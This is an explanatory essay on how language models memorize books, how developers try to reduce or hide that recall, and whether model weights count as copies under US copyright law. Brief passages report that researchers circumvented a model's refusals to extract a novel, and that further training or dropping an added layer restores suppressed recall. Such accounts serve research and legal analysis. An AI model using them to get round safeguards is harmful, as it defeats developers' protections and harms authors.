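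Deduplication does not eliminate memorization, however. The developers of Pythia trained some of their models on deduplicated data, and *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) could still draw 20,000 memorized sequences for each of two such models from a public list. One reason is that near-duplicates survive a search for exact repeats. Research cited in *Merlin* found that an altered copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one. Duplication is also hard to define. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, for more capable models, two documents with the same meaning in different words can have nearly the same effect on training, though this finding concerns wasted training more than verbatim recall. A developer can delete extra files of a famous novel, but finding every edition, excerpt and quotation on the web is much harder.

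Another approach is the goldfish loss, introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), which leaves some of each passage's tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. The model still receives those tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. A fixed rule based on the preceding tokens selects which ones to skip, so they are the same each time the passage comes up. Otherwise the model would learn on the second reading the tokens it had missed on the first.

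Skipping one token in 50 may not sound like much, but the effect compounds. A 500-token passage then has about ten tokens that the model must guess. If it has an even chance with each and knows the rest perfectly, it will produce the whole passage with probability

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.1\%$$

By the same calculation, a 50-token passage has only one gap, and the model would get through the passage half the time. In experiments, the model mostly doesn't continue the passage after guessing a wrong word at a gap. If it did, it would still produce a near-verbatim copy.

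*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with and without the goldfish loss, using books from Project Gutenberg. Its measure, Rouge-L, is the share of the original that appears in the output in the right order. After 128 repetitions, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most 500-token test passages, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. The goldfish models did about as well on standard tests of ability, and sometimes better.

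The largest trial so far used Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their developers planted Gutenberg texts in the 15 trillion tokens of training data, repeating some of them up to 128 times. *Apertus* (2025) reports that both models scored about 0.18 on these texts, the same as on Gutenberg texts left out of training. Only 22 of 10,672 test passages scored 0.7 or more.

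All 22 came from works like Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many versions of these, and a different line break is enough to change which tokens the rule skips. The model can then learn from one version what it missed in another. This is a serious weakness for copyright, because the novels that models memorize most probably also have the most versions online.

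It is hard to tell how much the goldfish loss reduced Apertus's abilities. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the successor models, reports that fully open models still trail models whose developers release only the weights. But the Apertus team also used only permissively licensed sources and removed pages from websites whose owners had opted out, so the gap doesn't show the effect of the goldfish loss alone.

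Ghosal and colleagues took a third approach, which lets the model memorize but tries to control where. They reserved some of the network's units for memorization, and each training document switched on its own fixed selection of them. Other documents seldom overwrote what these units had learned, so wording specific to one document tended to collect there. After training, the researchers deleted the reserved units. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this closed at least half the gap between how well the model predicted repeated stories and new ones. The models predicted new text as well as an ordinary model did. However, the largest of them trained on only 2 billion tokens, and the method needs a reliable label for every repeated document. It tolerated errors in about 10 per cent of the labels but worked much less well with errors in half of them.

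### Removing text and hiding it

Most models in use were not trained in these ways, so their developers would have to deal with memorized text after training. Unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with one such method, BalancedSubnet, which takes a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. BalancedSubnet reduced exact recitation of other passages from the same collection to 6 per cent. But the model could still complete 60 per cent of the historical quotations, and it often wrote nonsense when it came to a passage it had memorized. Its perplexity rose to 23.59, slightly higher than with the curvature edit.

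More targeted edits also leave many passages recoverable. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, collected 634 passages that the model OLMo-7B reproduced closely, and made at most five small changes to the weights for each. They then generated 21 continuations of each passage's opening, using several ways of choosing tokens. For 155 passages (24.45 per cent), at least one continuation still came close to the original. An earlier method left 32.02 per cent recoverable and needed about 75 times as many changes. The edits affected other predictions more in some models than in others.

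Hakimi and colleagues do not claim to have removed the underlying information. Neither do Merullo and colleagues, who expect that memorized text could resurface after further training.

Some methods leave the original weights unchanged, so the text is certainly still in them. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, 2026) adds a layer just before the model's output that discards fine detail. In Llama 3.1 8B, this layer cut the number of extractable passages from 1,506 to 106 for *Animal Farm* and from 1,264 to 163 for the first Harry Potter book. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 64.0 to 59.8. An ordinary extra layer lowered the score almost as much but left 502 passages of *Animal Farm* extractable, so the filtering itself seems to have caused little of the drop. Zhang and colleagues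 also leave the weights unchanged, but correct the model's internal signals as it runs, only at points where memorized text seems likely to come out.

These methods may protect users of a service quite well, and judges in US copyright cases have taken safeguards into account. But anyone with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B can run the model without the added layer and recover the passages. Refusal training alters the weights, but Liu and colleagues found in March 2026 that further training can restore a model's recall of books that safety training had suppressed.

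## Is a model more like a reader or a compressed file?

Developers can remove some of a model's ability to recite its training text, though sometimes they only hide it. Outside the laboratory, people mostly argue about such findings through comparisons. AI companies compare a model to a person who has learned from books, while their critics compare it to a compressed file, such as a JPEG photograph or an MP3 song. The comparison matters legally because an MP3 of a song is plainly a copy of it, whereas nobody sues a reader for remembering a book.

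### Schoolchildren and language models

In June 2025, two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed about comparing a model to a reader. A group of authors had sued Anthropic, arguing among other things that models like Claude would cause an explosion of works competing with theirs. Judge William Alsup answered in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well", which would also lead to competing works.

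Alsup applied the comparison to memory too. He wrote that making people pay each time they recall a book would be "unthinkable", and that someone who memorized the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not violate the Copyright Act. The authors objected that computers should not be free to do whatever people do. Alsup distinguished the decision they cited, which concerned a search tool for court opinions, but he said little about why a model should count as a reader.

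Two days later, in the authors' case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court called the schoolchildren comparison an "inapt analogy" (*Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2025). He reasoned that teaching children to write is nothing like creating a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity.

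This exchange was about competition and did not depend on whether the models had memorized anything. Alsup assumed the authors were right that training had memorized their works by compressing copies into the model, and he still compared the model to a reader. He could accept both comparisons because the authors did not allege that Claude had shown infringing text to any user. He said such an allegation would have made it a different case.

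The U.S. Copyright Office had rejected the human-learning argument a month earlier, partly because people have no general right to copy things in order to learn. A student who copied every book in the library could not rely on fair use. That is a good reply to Sam Altman's "right to learn", but it concerns the copies a company makes for training, not what the model retains.

The Office also argued that people keep "only imperfect impressions" of what they read, filtered through their personalities and experience, whereas AI training involves perfect copies and produces a model that creates at superhuman speed and scale. This doesn't quite compare like with like, because the perfect copies are the files used in training, and a person reading a book also has a perfect copy in front of them. A fair test of memory would compare what a person can recall after reading with what a model can output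 after training.

### What people retain

People who read a story usually remember its content but forget most of its wording. In *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory*, Zhong, Can and colleagues (2024) showed each of eleven stories, 19 to 194 clauses long, to 100 people online and asked them to recall it as closely as they could. On average, people's accounts covered about half of a story's clauses, and each clause in an account covered more of the story when the story was longer.

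The researchers explain this by supposing that people remember a story as a tree, with the whole plot at the top and details below. Each point branches into at most four, and working memory lets people descend only to the fourth level. They can therefore recall at most $4^3$, or 64, clauses, however long the story is. The experiments did not include anything as long as a novel, so applying the limit to novels is an extrapolation. Llama 3.1 70B behaves quite differently with a book it has memorized, because each passage it gets right makes it more likely to get the next one right.

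People also depend more on meaning than language models do. In *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023), people recalled a scrambled story less well than a list of random words, perhaps because they suppressed whatever didn't fit a coherent account. Language models can memorize long strings of random tokens, an ability the capacity experiments relied on.

Still, ordinary readers retain more of an author's wording than they realize. Kuhbandner (2020), in *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, had 41 students read 32 pages of a book about the brain, supposedly to judge how well it taught its subject. He then showed them two versions of each page that differed in one unimportant word, such as the German equivalents of "current" and "present", and asked which they had read. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and a formula corrects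 for it:

$$\text{words remembered} = 2 \times \text{percentage correct} - 100$$

The students chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, which means they remembered about 21 per cent of the words. A week later they remembered about 7 per cent, a result barely distinguishable from chance, and they nearly always thought they were guessing.

Recognizing a word is much easier than producing it, and none of this suggests that the students could have recited a page. But language models also memorize some text too weakly for anyone to extract, as Llama 3.1 70B did with passages of *The Da Vinci Code*. So the Office is right that most human memory of books is imperfect, but most of a model's memory of books is imperfect too.

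### People who memorize whole books

A few people can do what Claude did with *1984*. In *Memorising Milton's Paradise Lost*, Seamon, Punjabi and Busch (2010) tested John Basinger, who began learning the poem at 58 and nine years later recited all 12 books, more than 60,000 words, over three days.

When Basinger was 74, the researchers read him two lines from each of 24 places in the poem and asked for the next ten, giving him a few more words if he was stuck. An extraction test similarly prompts a model with a short passage from a text and compares its continuation with the original. Basinger got 88 per cent of the words right. His recall was nearly perfect in most places but fell to 42 per cent in the middle of Book VII and 24 per cent in the middle of Book XI. Claude's 95.8 per cent for the first Harry Potter book is of the same order, but it comes from a different measure, so the two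 figures don't show which memory was better.

Many Muslims memorize the Qur'an, which at 77,449 words is nearly as long as the first Harry Potter book. In *Does learning the Qur'an improve memory capacity?*, Black, Mushtaq and colleagues (2020) played recorded verses to ten people who had memorized it and asked them to continue. Five of them did not understand Arabic but performed as well as the others. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people, like machines, can store a text word for word, even without understanding it.

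The extent and exactness of a model's recall therefore distinguish it less clearly from a reader who has studied a text many times than from one who has read it once. Someone who reads a novel once cannot recite it, but a model may go through a famous novel hundreds of times, because its training data contains so many copies and excerpts. Basinger's repetition was on a similar scale. He estimated that he had studied the poem for 3,000 to 4,000 hours, and he needed about three hours to recite two of its 12 books. At that pace, he could recite the whole poem about 170 times in 3,000 hours. In the experiments with Gutenberg texts, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters recited most test passages almost perfectly after 128 repetitions.

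The amount of text that one model can hold is more unusual. Claude reproduced nearly all of four books and long stretches of several others, though nobody had set out to make it memorize any of them. Some people have reportedly memorized more, including Hebrew scholars in Poland who had learned the entire Talmud, but Seamon and colleagues note that these accounts are mostly anecdotal.

### A memory that anyone can download

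Basinger can recite *Paradise Lost* or write it out, but anyone else who wants to know it by heart will need years of practice too. A model's weights, however, are a file that a computer can copy exactly without repeating any of the training. Meta's Llama models are free, as Chhabria's order notes, and everyone who downloads one receives whatever it has memorized.

This probably matters more for authors than any difference in accuracy. Nobody treats a person's memory as an infringing copy, and there is little reason to. Someone who knows a novel by heart can harm its sales only by performing it or writing it down, and copyright law can deal with both. Applying the law only to the output might also work for a model that stays on a company's servers behind effective filters, which is roughly the situation Alsup described. It works much less well for downloadable weights, because the memory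 itself circulates and the developer no longer controls the output.

### The case for calling it compression

The journalist Alex Reisner argued in a January 2026 article in *The Atlantic* that the book extractions undermine the comparison between a model and a reader. He said a model stores information and accesses it, rather than absorbing it as a human mind does. Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, quotes Reisner's conclusion that large language models "don't 'learn'—they copy".

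Reisner prefers the term "lossy compression", which he says many AI developers use. Lossy compression makes a file smaller by discarding some detail, so opening the file gives only an approximation of the original, whereas a lossless format such as ZIP restores the original exactly. JPEG and MP3 are lossy formats, and a Munich court has compared OpenAI's model to them.

Some of Reisner's best evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model. Given the caption of a promotional picture for the television show *Garfunkel and Oates*, the model generated a near-exact copy with smudges like those in a heavily compressed photograph. A researcher showed Reisner how to obtain several dozen such copies. He also reports that Llama 3.1 70B, given the first sentence of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", produced more than 10,000 words verbatim, about two-thirds of the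 essay.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the size of Stable Diffusion. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could re-create any of them. In a comment that the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, the advocacy group Public Knowledge argued that the model, at four gigabytes, could not contain its 80,000 gigabytes of training images.

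Public Knowledge is right that the model could not have stored the whole collection. If the collection has about two billion images, a four-gigabyte model has room for two bytes per image, enough for two letters of text. Mostaque's claim that the model can re-create "any" of the images therefore cannot be true in the ordinary sense of re-creating a picture. But the model had room for some of them, and Reisner's several dozen copies are evidence that it stored some.

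### How prediction becomes compression

Language models can literally compress text, because any program that predicts text can also compress it. The better a model predicts a passage, the smaller the compressed version.

If two people have the same model, one can send the other a passage using a method called arithmetic coding. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to the probability the model assigns it. The sender keeps the share of the actual first token, divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the passage. The sender then transmits a number from the small interval that remains. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and recovers each token by checking which share contains the number.

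The width of the last interval is the product of all the token probabilities, which is the probability of the passage. A narrow interval takes more digits to specify than a wide one. In binary digits, or bits, a passage with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$, which equals the sum of the costs of its tokens:

$$\text{bits} \approx -\log_2 p = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

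*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the same sum. In practice the code may be a bit or two longer, because it must be a whole number of bits.

If a model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.99, the whole passage costs less than one bit. At 0.2 per token, it costs more than a hundred:

$$50 \times -\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.7 \qquad\qquad 50 \times -\log_2 0.2 \approx 116$$

Stored as plain text, 50 tokens would take about 1,600 bits, so even the less predictable passage shrinks a good deal.

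The same calculation shows how few bits it takes to send a memorized novel. Llama 3.1 70B gives each 50-token stretch of the first Harry Potter book a probability of more than 95 per cent, and at 95 per cent a stretch takes about 0.07 bits. The book has roughly 2,100 such stretches, so the sender could transmit all of it in about 160 bits, the size of twenty letters of plain text. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because the model gets a few details wrong. A novel of the same length that the model had never seen would take at least 70 bits per stretch, or about 147,000 bits in total.

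When training raises the probability a model gives to the next token, it also reduces the number of bits needed to encode that token. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the usual way of training language models as having a "maximum-compression objective". Reisner's term is correct in this sense.

### A decoder without its file

The receiver can't read the 160 bits without the model, so a fair count of the compressed size has to include the weights. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia data to 8.9 per cent of its original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the program gzip. With the weights included, however, the total for Llama was 14 times the size of the original data.

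For the same reason, a model by itself is not a compressed version of everything it was trained on. Recovering all of Llama 3.1 70B's training text would require both the weights and the code for every passage. At four bits per token, the estimate used earlier for English prose, the code for 15 trillion tokens would fill 7.5 terabytes, more than fifty times the size of the weights. Training saves the decoder but not the code, so the model can reliably produce a passage unaided only if the passage's code is close to zero bits. The model is close to a compressed file, in the everyday sense, of the first Harry Potter book, but for most of its training text it is more like a decompression program without the compressed file.

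A model can also compress data that it has not stored. Delétang and colleagues gave Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, small pieces of greyscale photographs and recorded speech. It compressed them better than formats designed for the purpose:

| Data | Chinchilla 70B | Specialized format |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 43.4% of original size | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Speech | 16.4% of original size | 30.3% (FLAC) |

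These percentages don't count the size of the model's weights. Even so, Chinchilla must have picked up regularities in each photograph and recording as it processed them, since it can hardly have memorized them from text. Some much smaller models, trained only on Wikipedia, made the same photographs larger. Chinchilla's ability to pick up regularities is a kind of learning, and it shrinks data just as memorization does. So a model's ability to compress data doesn't show that it copies instead of learning.

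### Why an MP3 is a poor guide

Sag, a law professor, calls the compression label "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". He thinks the process could equally well be called abstraction or learning, but that "compression" makes people think of MP3s and JPEGs, which they treat as interchangeable with the originals. These formats discard the same kinds of detail from every file, following rules that engineers set in advance, so an MP3 encoder does not keep one song intact and lose most of the next.

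Sag concludes that evidence of memorization for one work doesn't prove that a model has memorized everything else to a similar degree, and that talk of compression is a way to avoid the work of finding out. Book-by-book measurements support the first point, since Llama 3.1 70B memorized far more of *Harry Potter* than of *Sandman Slim*.

His objection is weaker once someone has done the work for a particular book. Where memorization is nearly complete, the comparison with an MP3 is, if anything, too favorable to the model's developer, because an MP3 only approximates the original recording, while Llama reproduced long passages of Harry Potter exactly. Reisner himself describes such passages as "losslessly" compressed.

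The two kinds of loss also look different. When a JPEG file keeps less detail, the picture becomes blurry or blocky but remains recognizable. When a language model lacks the information to continue a book, it usually writes something else in fluent prose, and a reader who didn't know the book couldn't tell where the text had departed from it.

Close paraphrase fits the idea of lossy compression better. In *A Game of Thrones*, Jon glimpses "a pale shape moving through the trees", and a GPT-4.1 passage quoted in The Atlantic has "a pale shape, slipping between the trunks". The second phrase resembles a degraded copy of the first. But a person retelling the scene from memory might write much the same thing, so close paraphrase also best fits the comparison with a reader.

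The U.S. Copyright Office points out that a JPEG is only numbers. It represents a picture as a series of waves and stores a number for each wave. The companies therefore cannot rebut the comparison between a model and a compressed file by saying that a model is only numbers.

### Does a model look up its next word?

Reisner goes further and describes a model as a database of contexts and likely next tokens. He imagines the model following a path through a forest of possible sentences. He objects to Google's statement that models store "patterns in human language", because the predictions come from particular books and articles. He has a fair point about their source, but simple arithmetic rules out the database as an account of how the model makes them.

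A database with an entry for each token in Llama 3.1's training text would have more than 200 entries for every weight in the 70B model. Storing only short contexts could save space, but the number of possible contexts grows too fast with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible contexts of two tokens and 125 trillion of three. Most of these never occur, but two or three tokens are too little context to follow a sentence, let alone a plot.

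A database returns nothing for a context it doesn't contain. Most prompts of more than a few words are new, but a model still gives useful probabilities for them because what it learned from one sentence affects how it continues another. Chinchilla's results with photographs are an extreme case, since a table of phrases from books and websites would not help predict the brightness of the next pixel.

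The comparison to a compressed file fits heavily memorized text best. A user could not tell from the output alone whether Llama 3.1 70B had looked up the opening of Harry Potter, but the model produces it with the same network it uses to continue a sentence nobody has written before.

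## Are model weights a copy under US law?

A US court would have to decide whether model weights are a copy under the Copyright Act of 1976, which gives copyright owners the exclusive right to reproduce their works "in copies". Section 101, as published in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, defines copies as "material objects" in which a work is "fixed by any method now known or ...". People must also be able to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work from the object, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device".

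If the weights are a copy of a novel, the company infringes the copyright by making the model, unless it has a defence such as fair use. Lemley and Cooper point out that this is true even if no user ever sees a word of the novel. If the weights hold only information the model can use to assemble the novel, the output may infringe but the model probably doesn't.

### The definition applied to weights

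Under US law, a copy must be a material object. Weights are numbers, but they are stored on physical drives and memory chips, and Lemley and Cooper consider it beyond doubt that computers meet this requirement. Strictly speaking, the copy would be the drive that holds the weights, and anyone who downloaded the weights would make another copy.

A work is "fixed" when its embodiment is stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it "for a period of more than transitory duration". Two appeals court rulings indicate how long that is. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), the court found that software loaded into a computer's working memory was fixed because it stayed there long enough for a technician to use it to diagnose faults. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company's equipment held each piece of a television programme for no more than 1.2 seconds, and the court found no fixation.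 Weights are lists of numbers that last as long as somebody keeps the file and change only if someone trains the model further, so the U.S. Copyright Office considers them fixed.

However, the novel itself has to be fixed in the weights, and their stability doesn't guarantee that. A file of random numbers is just as stable and contains no novel. So the hard part of the definition is whether anyone can reproduce the novel from the weights.

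A user can reproduce the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B with a computer running ordinary software and a prompt of only a few characters. It doesn't matter that the text is encoded as numbers scattered across a network in a way nobody fully understands, because the Copyright Act covers fixation by "any method" and defines literary works as including those expressed in "numbers, or other verbal or numerical symbols". It is enough that a machine can reproduce the work, even if nobody has used one to do so.

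Section 101 says that a work is fixed when its embodiment is made "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this means that no unauthorized reproduction, such as a pirated book, would be a copy. Courts have ignored this flaw or failed to notice it. Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges cannot rely on the plain meaning of the statute and may have to consider its purpose. One badly drafted phrase is weak support for that conclusion, since courts have applied the rest of the definition for decades. Lemley and Cooper have a stronger argument that Congress did not have in mind a machine that may give a different answer each time.

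### Memorized text that doesn't matter in law

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's weights encode, in the technical sense, almost all of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but this has no consequences under US copyright law because both books are in the public domain.

Books still in copyright also contain material that the copyright doesn't cover, such as facts, quotations from other authors and the standard copyright notice. Copying a protected passage can infringe only if the amount copied is more than trivial (*de minimis*). A court might well dismiss one memorized 50-token passage from a long novel as trivial, but it would be much less likely to dismiss a chapter.

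Courts sometimes also excuse the copying of a whole work as *de minimis* if hardly anyone would notice it, as when a picture hangs briefly in the background of a film scene. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a judge might treat a memorized book the same way if a company's safeguards make it very difficult to extract. They admit that this would extend the existing doctrine, and they cite a study of past cases in which the *de minimis* argument usually failed. The argument would also offer little protection for open-weight models, because anyone can run them without those safeguards.

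In other respects, the legal sense is broader than the technical one. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization requires a near-exact copy, while copyright requires only substantial similarity. A federal appeals court said in 1947 that infringement includes copying with "colorable alterations to disguise the piracy". GPT-4.1's retelling of the opening of *A Game of Thrones* didn't count as near-verbatim recall, but a jury might find it substantially similar to George R.R. Martin's scene. If a model reliably produced a retelling like that, a lawyer could argue that its weights are a copy of the scene even though the model has not memorized the words.

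### The case for calling the weights a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law. They reject the view that a model is a neutral tool and that copying happens only when a user enters a prompt. OpenAI took roughly that view when the *New York Times* sued it, calling the newspaper's prompts misuse and "not typical or allowed user activity".

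The economist Tyler Cowen defended OpenAI by joking that the *Times*, by its own reasoning, should sue the toothpick company. He said that if one measures a toothpick from its tip to exactly the right point, writes the length in binary and translates the digits into English, the result is the newspaper's lead article for that day.

The arithmetic shows what is wrong with the comparison. A toothpick is about 6.5 centimetres long, and an atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre wide. Even someone who could measure to the nearest atom would have only about 650 million points to choose from:

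$$\log_2\left(\frac{0.065}{10^{-10}}\right) \approx 29\ \text{bits}$$

At eight bits per character, that is enough for three letters. To get a whole article, the person measuring would have to make up the remaining digits, which amounts to supplying the article themselves. By contrast, researchers extracted the first Harry Potter book from Llama by supplying only "Mr. and Mrs. D".

Cooper and Grimmelmann also reject the comparison with a video recorder, which copies any programme equally well. A model is much better at producing some texts than others, because of what its developer trained it on. However, they don't claim that the copies infringe, and they take no position on the pending lawsuits.

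The U.S. Copyright Office expressed a similar view more cautiously in 2025, writing that there is "a strong argument" that copying the weights implicates the reproduction right for whatever the model has memorized. In one of its examples, an image model given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz" generated a nearly identical copy of a portrait from its training data. The name contains none of the portrait's expression, so the expression must have come from the model. The Office limits its conclusion to models that have retained substantial protectable expression from the work in question. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cites no case in support, and courts don't have to follow its reports.

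### Scholars who disagree

Aline Larroyed argued in a 2025 paper that models do not store files, so memorization is a misleading metaphor and irrelevant to copyright. Lemley and Cooper reply that "memorization" is also a technical term for something researchers can measure, and that the storage format doesn't matter. The statute's reference to "any method" supports them.

Oren Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas, has a more serious objection. As Lemley and Cooper describe it, he reads current law as treating something as a copy only if it communicates a work to people. Nobody reads weights, so on this view they are not copies, however much of a novel a program could recover from them. A chapter that appears on a user's screen would still be a copy. Haviv and colleagues, who compared extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, take a similar view of the law. They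 add that what models memorize is mostly generic, functional or weakly protected by copyright.

A rule like Bracha's is hard to find in the statute, although it would be sensible because authors lose readers to text that people can read. The definition covers objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", and the "or" means that reproduction is enough. Courts have also protected unpublished letters, including J.D. Salinger's, and the Act uses the same definition of a copy for protected works and infringing objects. The legal writer Jay Dratler has complained that the argument that a copy must communicate keeps coming back.

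The claim about generic material is true of some memorized text, but plainly not of *1984* or the first Harry Potter book.

### Text that comes out only some of the time

A model with fixed weights may reproduce a passage on one attempt and write something different on the next, unlike a disk, which plays the same film every time. No US court had dealt with a copy that varies like this, so Lemley and Cooper look for guidance in cases about gardens and video games.

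In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), a federal appeals court refused to protect a garden under copyright law because its appearance was "too inherently variable" to be fixed. Lemley and Cooper think the court went too far, because planting and pruning make a garden fairly predictable. Even if the court was right, the comparison to a model is weak, because a garden itself changes from week to week, while a model's weights stay the same and only its output varies.

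Video games are a closer comparison. In *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982), a company accused of copying an arcade game argued that the game's images were not fixed because they depended on what the player did. The court disagreed because many of the sights and their order stayed constant from one game to the next. A memorized passage also stays constant through many runs of a model, while other parts of the output change.

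Lemley suggested to The Atlantic that a model might hold instructions for making a copy rather than the copy itself. That distinction would not necessarily help an AI company, because in *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998) a court found infringement in files that worked this way. Micro Star sold new levels that players had created for a game. The files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions for which of its images to display and where, but the court still held that they infringed as derivative works. The level files at least relied on artwork stored elsewhere, whereas a model that recites a novel has no other source for the words.

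On the other side, Lemley and Cooper mention *No Man's Sky*, a game that generates each planet when the player arrives. They expect a court would say that the planet was not in the game before then, although nobody has litigated the question.

They divide works by how easily a model reproduces them. Where a model can reproduce a book deterministically from a short prompt, as Llama 3.1 70B does with the first Harry Potter book, they expect a court to find a copy or something close enough to one. Where thousands of attempts produce nothing, as with *Sandman Slim*, they see no copy in any meaningful legal sense. For works that emerge only after hundreds or thousands of tries, they think it likely that the model holds no copy and that the text comes into being when the model outputs it.

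Part of their reasoning is that generating text is too brief to count as fixation. A congressional report on the 1976 Act excluded works "captured momentarily in the 'memory' of a computer". But duration doesn't separate strongly memorized text from weakly memorized text very well. The computation is just as brief, and the weights last just as long, whether Llama is reproducing Harry Potter or a weakly memorized passage. The two cases differ in how probable the weights make the text.

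Even that is awkward to measure, because the result depends on how the program chooses tokens. At 95 per cent for each of the first Harry Potter book's roughly 2,100 stretches of 50 tokens, random sampling from Llama would get through all of them without an error with probability

$$0.95^{2{,}100} \approx 10^{-47}$$

The real chance would be higher, since Llama's probabilities were above 95 per cent. Still, a court that required random sampling to produce a perfect copy might find that the model contains no copy of a book that beam search recovers almost exactly every time.

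For weakly memorized works, it also matters whether the question is about the whole book or a passage. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of producing a passage on each try, it has about a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once in a thousand tries. But it would produce ten such passages in a row only about once in $10^{30}$ tries. For such a work, it makes more sense to ask whether the weights contain copies of some passages than whether they contain a copy of the book.

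### How easy must extraction be?

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work can be "extracted from the model with relatively little effort". This would fit how judges tend to deal with new technology, and it explains why nobody thinks a word processor contains *Hamlet*. Lemley's past clients include Anthropic, Meta and Stability AI, though he had none as of July 2026. The test he and Cooper propose doesn't obviously favour either side.

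However, the test is vague about whose effort counts. Typing the same prompt a thousand times is tedious for a person, but a script can do it unattended. The test also makes a model's legal status depend on the progress of research. If someone published a better extraction technique, an unchanged file could become a copy of books it hadn't been a copy of before.

One could defend that result by arguing that the technique merely reveals what was already there, but that argument is closer to Cooper and Grimmelmann's position, under which a work is in the model if anyone can reconstruct it by any means. The statute gives their position some support, because it defines a "machine" or "device" as "one now known or later developed", and its definition of a copy doesn't require the machine to be easy to use. Courts may end up applying the functional test, but it adds a condition that isn't in the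 statute.

A developer would have trouble applying the test to its own model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used more than a year of processor time to test about 0.1 per cent of the books in Books3 on Llama models. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take over a thousand years of processor time, and Books3 is only a small part of Meta's training data for the models.

Lemley and Cooper are unhappy with their own answer. They would prefer to hold a company liable for the copies its model outputs, but not for text that stays in the weights unseen. They say Congress could make that change by deleting the word "reproduced" from the statute, but they don't recommend asking it to, because they fear that lobbying would make the law worse. Courts could also extend the rulings on buffers to cover weights, but those rulings concerned copies that lasted seconds.

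### Three results from the January 2026 study

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book in response to plain requests to continue. This is the easiest of the study's results to classify. Cooper and Grimmelmann would call the model a copy of at least that much of the book, and the Copyright Office's "strong argument" applies. The extraction was also cheap and simple enough to count as little effort under Lemley and Cooper's test. Google couldn't defend itself by pointing to the missing quarter, because a copy of part of a book can infringe. Bracha's view is the only one under which the weights would not be a copy, but the output would still be one.

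Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 per cent of the same book, but only after the researchers had circumvented its refusals. For Cooper and Grimmelmann, the circumvention doesn't matter, because the text was in the weights before anyone evaded a safeguard. The implication of Lemley and Cooper's test is less clear. They mention such methods alongside the easier kinds of extraction, which suggests that they would still find a copy, but they also say that good safeguards might make a copy *de minimis*. It seems better to consider safeguards only when deciding whether a copy is *de minimis*. Otherwise a court might have to say that Gemini contains a copy of the book and Claude doesn't, although Claude output more of it.

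Gemini scored 0 per cent for near-verbatim recall of *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*. An author, who has the burden of proof, could not show from this score that the weights are a copy. The weights may still contain some of the book, because Gemini passed the study's first stage and the score leaves out shorter passages that could still matter in court. Claude produced 35.6 per cent of the same novel, so a finding about one company's model would not settle a case against another's.

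### What US courts have decided

Several plaintiffs argued that a model is a derivative work (the legal term for adaptations such as translations and films) simply because its developer trained it on their works. This argument didn't require proof of memorization. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said that the Llama models could not function without the expressive information taken from their books. Judge Chhabria called this theory "nonsensical" in November 2023. A judge had dismissed a similar claim by artists against Stability AI earlier that year.

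A derivative work, like a copy, has to be substantially similar to the original in its protected expression. Training on a novel doesn't make a file of weights similar to it. Courts have also rejected the argument that a model's outputs are derivative works just because of what it was trained on. Most recently, in May 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed such a claim about a music generator's outputs.

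These rulings leave room for a claim based on memorization. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had not alleged that Llama could output actual copies of their books. The artists suing Stability AI amended their complaint, and in 2024 the judge let them proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used the finished model. He wrote that the model might contain their works as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" and that this was no obstacle to their claim at that stage. He decided only that their allegations were sufficient, and they still had to prove them. The Office agrees with distinguishing claims that allege memorization from those that don't.

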